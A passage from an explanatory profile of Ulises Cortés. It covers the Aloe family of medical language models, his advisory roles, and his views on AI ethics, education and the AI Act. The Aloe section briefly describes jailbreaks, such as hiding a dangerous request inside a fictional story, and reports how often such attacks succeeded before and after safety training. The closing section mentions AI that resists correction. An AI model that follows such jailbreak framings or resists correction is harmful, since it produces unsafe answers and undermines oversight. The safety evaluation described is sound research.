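Cortés was the first and corresponding author, so it is reasonable to credit him with much of the ethical argument. But the data analysis drew on a separate technical study by Raquel Pérez-Arnal, Garcia-Gasulla and others, which does not list Cortés as an author. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC researchers study mobility in Spain during the COVID-19 pandemic period* presents research on the same data, covering all 17 Spanish regions over four months, as a possible tool for future crises.

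### Aloe, a family of medical language models

HPAI's later work on medicine uses large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions. Garcia-Gasulla led the development of Aloe, a family of such models for healthcare. *Aloe* (Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2024) presented the first versions in May 2024, and *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) described a second generation, Aloe Beta, a year later.

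Training a model from scratch would have cost tens of millions of dollars, so the team adapted models that other developers had released. For Aloe Beta, it chose two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 72 billion. These models had done well on medical questions before adaptation, and their licences allowed the team to publish the results.

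#### How the team adapted the models

The main step was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make good answers to sample requests more likely. The team assembled about two million examples. About 1.6 million were medical and covered 20 kinds of task, such as answering exam questions, summarising reports and suggesting diagnoses. The other 400,000 were about general subjects, because a model trained only on medicine can lose abilities it had before.

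Other language models wrote about two in five of the medical examples. Many exam datasets give only the correct letter, which teaches a model little about reasoning, so the team gave Llama 3.1 each question with its correct answer and had it write a step-by-step explanation. This produced 420,000 examples cheaply. However, a model given the answer can write a persuasive but faulty argument for it, and checking the final letter will not reveal the fault.

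Before training, the team removed duplicates, the least informative examples and any that another model flagged as overlapping with the test questions. Without this last check, the model could have scored well because its training data included the answers.

Next, the team merged each fine-tuned model with the version that Meta or Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. Merging combines the parameters of two models of the same design into one model of the same size. The team hoped to keep the medical knowledge of the fine-tuned model and the other model's general skill at following instructions.

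The last stage of training used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The team first used about 250,000 pairs on medicine, general preferences and safety. It then trained the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, for instance by putting a dangerous request in a fictional story.

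This work used little of MareNostrum 5's capacity. Fine-tuning the largest model took 96 GPUs 57 hours, and the final training runs for all four models used about 15,800 GPU-hours, which the machine's AI section can provide in less than four hours. The total excludes the trial runs the team needed to choose its settings. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate emissions of about 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

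#### What the tests found

The fairest comparison for each Aloe model is the original developer's instruction-following version, because a hospital could download that instead. The exam scores below are the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The attack rates are the share of jailbreak attempts that produced an unsafe answer, so lower is better.

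| Base model | Exam score, developer's version | Exam score, Aloe | Attacks that worked, developer's version | Attacks that worked, Aloe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 67.0 | 70.4 | 29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.2 | 67.9 | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 80.8 | 80.9 | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 80.3 | 82.5 | 14% | 8% |

Adaptation improved the Qwen models by two to three points but barely helped the Llama models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspect that Meta had already used medical data in its own version. The safety training roughly halved the rate of successful attacks on the two large models, but the smaller Llama model became easier to attack.

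The team also tried giving the models help during the exam. For each question, a program looked up five similar questions with worked answers, gave the model the options in a different order on each of 20 attempts, and combined the results. This raised the largest model's average to 85.7 and helped the small ones more.

Part of that gain may be specific to the exams. The worked answers came from the training sections of two of the four question sets, and scores improved most on those two. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 16 points on one of them, MedQA, but fewer than five on CareQA, a set of official exam questions from 2024 that was not in the lookup collection. The CareQA gain is probably a better guide to how much the method would help elsewhere.

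Exams are also a poor imitation of medical work. On tasks that required written answers, the largest Aloe model wrote clinical notes that were closer to the reference texts than its Qwen counterpart's, but it was worse at sorting medical texts into categories.

The team then asked 49 medical evaluators to choose between pairs of answers to health questions from Reddit. Across 695 choices, no model was significantly better than another. The abstract says that professionals "often" preferred Aloe, which is literally true, but they preferred the unadapted models about as often.

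The abstract also calls the models "competitive with the best private alternatives", a claim that is now out of date. The team compared Aloe with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedPalm-2, both from 2023, using scores from earlier papers instead of testing those two models itself. On MedQA, the largest Aloe model scored 80.7% and GPT-4 scored 81.4%. With the help of worked examples, they scored 85.9% and 90.2%. OpenAI had already released stronger models when the paper appeared in May 2025, and by December 2026 the leading models were several generations further on. Aloe's scores show what an open model could do in 2024, but they are not a good guide to choosing a medical model now.

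The training method is a more lasting contribution than the models themselves, because the team published the models, training data and code under permissive licences, so another group can repeat the steps on a newer base model. The team also published an assessment of the risks, which include fraudsters using a fluent medical model to pose as doctors.

HPAI has since extended the work to images with a model described in *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026). Garcia-Gasulla co-wrote the paper, but Cortés did not.

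Cortés probably contributed to Aloe as a senior colleague and head of the group. He is second to last of 14 authors on the 2024 paper, just before Garcia-Gasulla, and last of 13 on the 2025 paper, where Garcia-Gasulla is first and corresponding author. In computer science, the last author is often the person who runs the group, who may have shaped the project, found the money or advised on drafts. The order of names doesn't show which of these Cortés did. The technical credit belongs mainly to Garcia-Gasulla and the engineers.

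### Relations with Latin America

Cercle d'Economia described Cortés in 2024 as BSC's coordinator of international relations with Latin America. He is Mexican and had already handled international relations at UPC, so he is well suited to the role.

Cortés gave a speech at the ceremony in the Mexican consulate in Barcelona where Mateo Valero, BSC's director, was awarded the Order of the Aztec Eagle, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Políticos y científicos acompañan a Mateo Valero a la entrega*, which describes Cortés as head of the centre's AI group. The order is Mexico's highest distinction for foreigners, and Valero received it for his contribution to Mexican science, especially to high-performance computing there.

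The award shows that BSC's ties with Mexico were important to the Mexican government, but it honoured Valero's work. Cortés's results in the post are much harder to judge than his research, because his titles don't show which agreements, exchanges or joint projects he brought about.

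## Advice and public positions on AI ethics

Cortés has advised his university, a Catalan observatory, a Spanish agency and an international partnership on how people should develop and use AI. Public records usually list him as a member of these bodies without describing what he did there. His opinions are better documented, because he has set them out in speeches, articles and interviews.

### Advisory bodies

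UPC's ethics committee advises the university's governing bodies and reviews research projects before they start. It considers a study's design and social value, the protection of participants, and the balance of risks and benefits. Funders and journals increasingly ask for such a review. The committee received 36 requests in 2023 and 70 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Memòria Anual d'Activitats 2025* (CEUPC, 2026).

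Cercle d'Economia listed Cortés as a member in May 2024, but the committee's membership partly changed in June 2025. The committee asks anyone who wants to read its minutes to contact its office, so his part in its decisions is not public.

OEIAC, the Catalan observatory of AI ethics, is a chair at the Universitat de Girona and part of the Catalan government's AI strategy. Its main product is the PIO model (principles, indicators and observables), a questionnaire that organisations use to assess their own AI systems. They first identify their system's risk category under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, and then answer more than 130 questions on topics such as fairness, privacy and human control. OEIAC's *Memòria d'activitats 2025* also describes model clauses that public bodies can include in contracts when they buy AI systems. The questionnaire is a useful checklist, but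 a good result is weak evidence for anyone else because organisations grade themselves.

Cortés has advised OEIAC since 2020. The University of Girona lists him among its people, together with his doctoral supervisor López de Mántaras, his UPC colleague Gibert, and Baeza-Yates, the former director of BSC's AI Institute. His clearest contribution is as a speaker. On 13 November 2025, he closed OEIAC's annual seminar series with its director, Albert Sabater, and the philosopher Joan Manuel del Pozo, speaking about what it means to be human in the age of chatbots.

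Cortés was an expert in the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI, which brought governments and outside experts together on practical projects and merged with the OECD in mid-2024. The group studied who may use data and on what terms. OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists three projects for 2024, including one on governments as providers of data for AI. Cortés was one of ten people in that project's advisory group, according to *The role of governments as a provider of data for artificial intelligence* from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supported the work. Advisory groups usually comment on what others have written, so most of the credit belongs to the project's three co-leads, from Taiwan and India.

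In 2026 Cortés also joined the advisory committee of an "ideas laboratory" run by AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI. AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) lists nine academics as individual members but Cortés as BSC's representative. BSC, which builds AI systems, therefore helps advise the agency that supervises them. Five business associations also have representatives on the committee.

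### Joan Manuel del Pozo and the turn to ethics

Cortés dates his turn to ethics to 2017, though he had worked on rules for software long before that. Vázquez-Salceda's thesis was about norms, and the Carrel transplant system had to follow the law. The problem in that earlier work was how to make a program obey an institution's existing rules. Del Pozo instead asks what the program is for and whether people should use it at all.

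Del Pozo taught ancient and political philosophy at Girona and has translated Cicero into Catalan. He was a socialist member of the Spanish parliament from 1982 to 1996 and became Catalan minister of education in 2006. He sat on UPC's first ethics committee. Cortés called him "my friend and teacher" in a June 2026 speech for del Pozo's honorary doctorate, and said that del Pozo had reflected steadily on the ethics of digital technology since early 2017.

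In March 2020, Cortés gave a talk on the realities and limits of AI at a human rights conference, according to *Intel·ligència artificial i drets humans*, the proceedings published by the Catalan ombudsman (Síndic de Greuges de Catalunya). In 2021, he published a paper on the ethics of COVID-19 data.

Del Pozo's influence is easy to see in *Humanismo e Inteligencia Artificial un dialogo posible* (Cortés, 2024), the slides for a lecture in Santiago de Compostela. They quote del Pozo twice, once on the need for a less human-centred education and once on ethics as a condition of justice and democracy. The slide after the conclusions has a Latin sentence by Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century philosopher, about the desire to live intelligently. Del Pozo quoted the same sentence near the end of his 2026 speech. Cortés had used it publicly two years earlier, but it more likely came from del Pozo,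 a Latinist, than from Cortés, an engineer.

Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya published both 2026 speeches together. In his, Cortés says that people should not develop AI systems merely because they can. He offers five questions about them:

- What problem do the creators and sellers of the technology claim to solve?
- Whose problem is it?
- What new social and economic problems will the solution create?
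- Which people and institutions will it harm most?
- What changes in language and ways of thinking does it promote?

If a company offers a school a program that marks essays, the problem it addresses might be the teachers' workload or the education department's budget. The pupils may not have a problem at all, but they may learn to write whatever the program rewards. The questions help reveal the seller's assumptions, though they don't settle whether the school should buy the program.

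All five questions on the list closely match ones that Neil Postman, an American critic of technology, asked in *Building a Bridge to the 18th Century* (1999), though Cortés doesn't name him in the speech. Postman also asked a sixth, about who gains economic and political power from a new technology. Del Pozo raises this question in his reply, where he argues that whoever has the instruments has the power, and that American AI companies are using their power to avoid regulation.

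### Manipulation and misplaced agency

In his speech at Girona in December 2023, Cortés said that technology is not neutral, contrary to the view that a tool is neither good nor bad and that all the responsibility lies with its users. He had already given a good example in an interview with La Vanguardia (2022). He said that a social network lets one person run a hundred false identities because the extra traffic benefits the company. In this case, the harm comes partly from the network's design.

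He also told the newspaper that such networks replace political argument with slogans, which people repeat endlessly in the hope of making them true, and that whoever has the catchiest line wins. He believed AI could help democracy if governments regulated it, but that without regulation it had harmed democracy instead. Later, in the Girona speech, he said plainly that people use AI to misinform and manipulate citizens.

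In the 2024 slides, Cortés also argues that if a few companies' algorithms decide what people see, and do so for profit, the right of free access to information exists in law but not in practice. He therefore wants the state to protect it. He explains the incentives convincingly but doesn't measure how much political opinion has changed as a result, which is harder to do.

Cortés also complained at Girona that people wrongly ascribe agency to AI, which can hide who is responsible. If a bank tells a customer that "the algorithm" refused a loan, it draws attention away from the managers who chose the algorithm and set its limits. Computer science has encouraged the habit by calling some programs agents, and Cortés himself spent decades designing them. These programs do have agency in the technical sense, but his point holds for moral responsibility, which no court can assign to software.

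In an article for the Catalan business publication *Món Empresarial*, written no earlier than December 2023, Cortés compared language models to the oracle at Delphi. Ancient Greeks travelled a long way for an obscure poem that a priest had to interpret, whereas a chatbot's user instantly gets a confident answer that looks flawless and may be wrong. He warned businesses about biased answers, invented facts and leaks of industrial data, and advised readers to distrust oracles and language models alike. His own group built the Aloe models, which can also give confident but wrong answers. This work is consistent with his advice because the group publishes its data and tests, which gives users some means of checking an answer.

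### Licences for people who build AI

At Girona, Cortés also called for certifying people who build and apply AI. Unlike doctors and architects, programmers do not need a professional qualification to practise, even if their software ranks patients for treatment.

The AI Act mainly regulates systems and the organisations behind them. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. According to OEIAC's annual report, providers must show that these systems meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act comes closest to Cortés's idea in requiring organisations that use these systems to have competent, trained people oversee them. But each organisation decides who is competent, and no professional body can withdraw an overseer's right to work.

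That gap is the best argument for licences. A company can pay a fine and carry on, and the engineer who ignored a warning can move to another employer. An engineer who could lose a licence has a personal reason to refuse unsafe work and a stronger argument against a manager who insists on it. Cortés's slides include a moral version of this argument, borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, that people with access to knowledge have an obligation to use it responsibly.

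The main difficulty with requiring a licence to apply AI is deciding who needs one. A clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise a benefits claim is applying AI, and licensing everyone who does this would in effect mean licensing office work. Exams would also go out of date quickly. NCEES, the council that sets licensing exams for American engineers, tried something similar in 2013 when it introduced an exam in software engineering. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019. Few employers required the licence, so few programmers had reason to get one.

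Two lines in Cortés's own slides also count against his position. He writes that knowing ethics is not the same as being ethical, but an exam can test only the knowledge. He also warns that ethical labels can become marketing traps, and a certificate could easily become one.

A narrower version would avoid most of these problems. In European aviation, regulators approve the aircraft design and the maintenance company, but a licensed individual must also sign before an aircraft returns to service after maintenance. A similar rule for AI could require a licensed person to approve each high-risk system before a hospital or employer uses it. That would add personal responsibility to the AI Act without requiring a certificate from every programmer.

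### Generative AI in education and science

Cortés said at Girona that he actively opposes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in education and science. Two randomised trials from 2025 provide good evidence for and against its use in education.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* reports a trial that supports him. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer, and a control group had only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, probably because they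 had copied answers instead of working them out. The tutor group did about as well as the control group, so its gains in practice had produced no measurable learning.

Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues found a much better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They had 194 physics students at Harvard take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. But the experiment covered only two lessons and tested the students immediately afterwards, and Harvard students are unusually able and motivated. Teachers had also written the step-by-step solutions that the tutor followed.

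In his 2026 speech, Del Pozo relies on weaker evidence when he says that MIT has demonstrated "cognitive atrophy". He almost certainly means *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting what they had just written. This suggests that they were less engaged in the task, but it doesn't show that their brains had deteriorated. The researchers' own term was "cognitive debt".

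Cortés is therefore right to oppose giving students an unrestricted chatbot for exercises they are supposed to learn from. But the evidence doesn't support excluding every AI tutor that teachers have designed. Even if a school provides a carefully designed tutor, its students can still open an ordinary chatbot at home and get the answer.

His own university, UPC, has taken a different position. Its *Guia de bones pràctiques sobre l'ús de la intel·ligència artificial*, issued in July 2026, aims to promote responsible and ethical use of AI among staff and students. Cortés may have softened his view. In his June 2026 speech, he praised del Pozo for neither worshipping nor demonising technology in education, and for wanting schools to discuss the purpose of digital tools instead of serving as test laboratories for them.

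His later statements about AI in science are hard to reconcile with the Girona speech. In the 2024 slides, he welcomed faster discovery with AI tools but raised doubts about who owns the resulting knowledge and how to validate it. A year later, he praised MareNostrum 5 for helping AI generate hypotheses "at unprecedented speeds". He may object only to researchers who let a chatbot do their thinking or writing. His concern about validation is reasonable, but it applies less when others can check the result independently, as with a formal proof or a repeatable experiment.

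### Europe and the AI Act

Cortés (2025) praises MareNostrum 5 in *Empowering Europe's artificial intelligence and high-performance computing leadership*, an article for CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology. He argues that these universities are essential to European AI because they train specialists, do research and pass knowledge on to industry. He gives the example of UPC, which provides expertise and students, and BSC, which gives the students experience on its supercomputer.

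He blames Europe's weak industrial investment in AI on fragmented markets, cautious investors and complicated regulation. He wants the EU to speed up "clear, pro-innovation guidelines for the AI Act" and to promote AI services in industry and public administration. He also supports the EU's AI Factories, which give universities, small companies and others access to supercomputers, data and expertise. BSC hosts one of them.

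The tone here is very different from that of the Girona speech or the five questions of 2026. Cortés treats wider adoption as a way to raise productivity and doesn't ask whose problem each system would solve. This is partly because he was writing for technical universities about a computer that his university helps to fund. Both UPC and BSC would gain from the investment he recommends, so his case for it needs support from people with less at stake.

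However, his view of the AI Act is fairly consistent. In *Món Empresarial* he said that the law had come late but was the first attempt to control the technology without stopping research. Asking for clear guidelines is compatible with that, because a company that can't tell what the law requires may ignore it or abandon a useful product. His position also leaves room for public alternatives to commercial AI. In the Público interview *La IA puede ayudar en la regulación de la vivienda*, he said that AI could help to regulate housing, but that this conflicts with the interests of those who pay for the applications.

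### Loss of control over advanced AI

Cortés says almost nothing in these speeches and articles about whether people could lose control of highly capable AI. He comes closest in the 2024 slides, where he lists lethal autonomous weapons among the effects of AI on human autonomy and endorses a manifesto under which humans must make any decision that affects human rights. On one slide he compares humanity to Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice, struggling with nightmares produced by its own intelligence, but he then turns to changes in work, values and business rather than to a machine that resists correction.

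Cortés's silence on AI risk seems deliberate. He began the lecture by listing things he is not, including a philosopher, a futurologist and a neo-Luddite. He then quoted a researcher, K. Baxter, who avoids telling people about AI risk because "my authority is not well-calibrated". Diego Perino, the director of BSC's AI Institute, has been more outspoken, telling Europa Press in September 2026 that "we are not close to a catastrophe" from AI.

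Cortés could discuss control without making predictions, which he is sensibly cautious about. He has long asked how to measure what a machine knows, and anyone who wants to keep an advanced system under control needs an answer, however likely they think disaster is.
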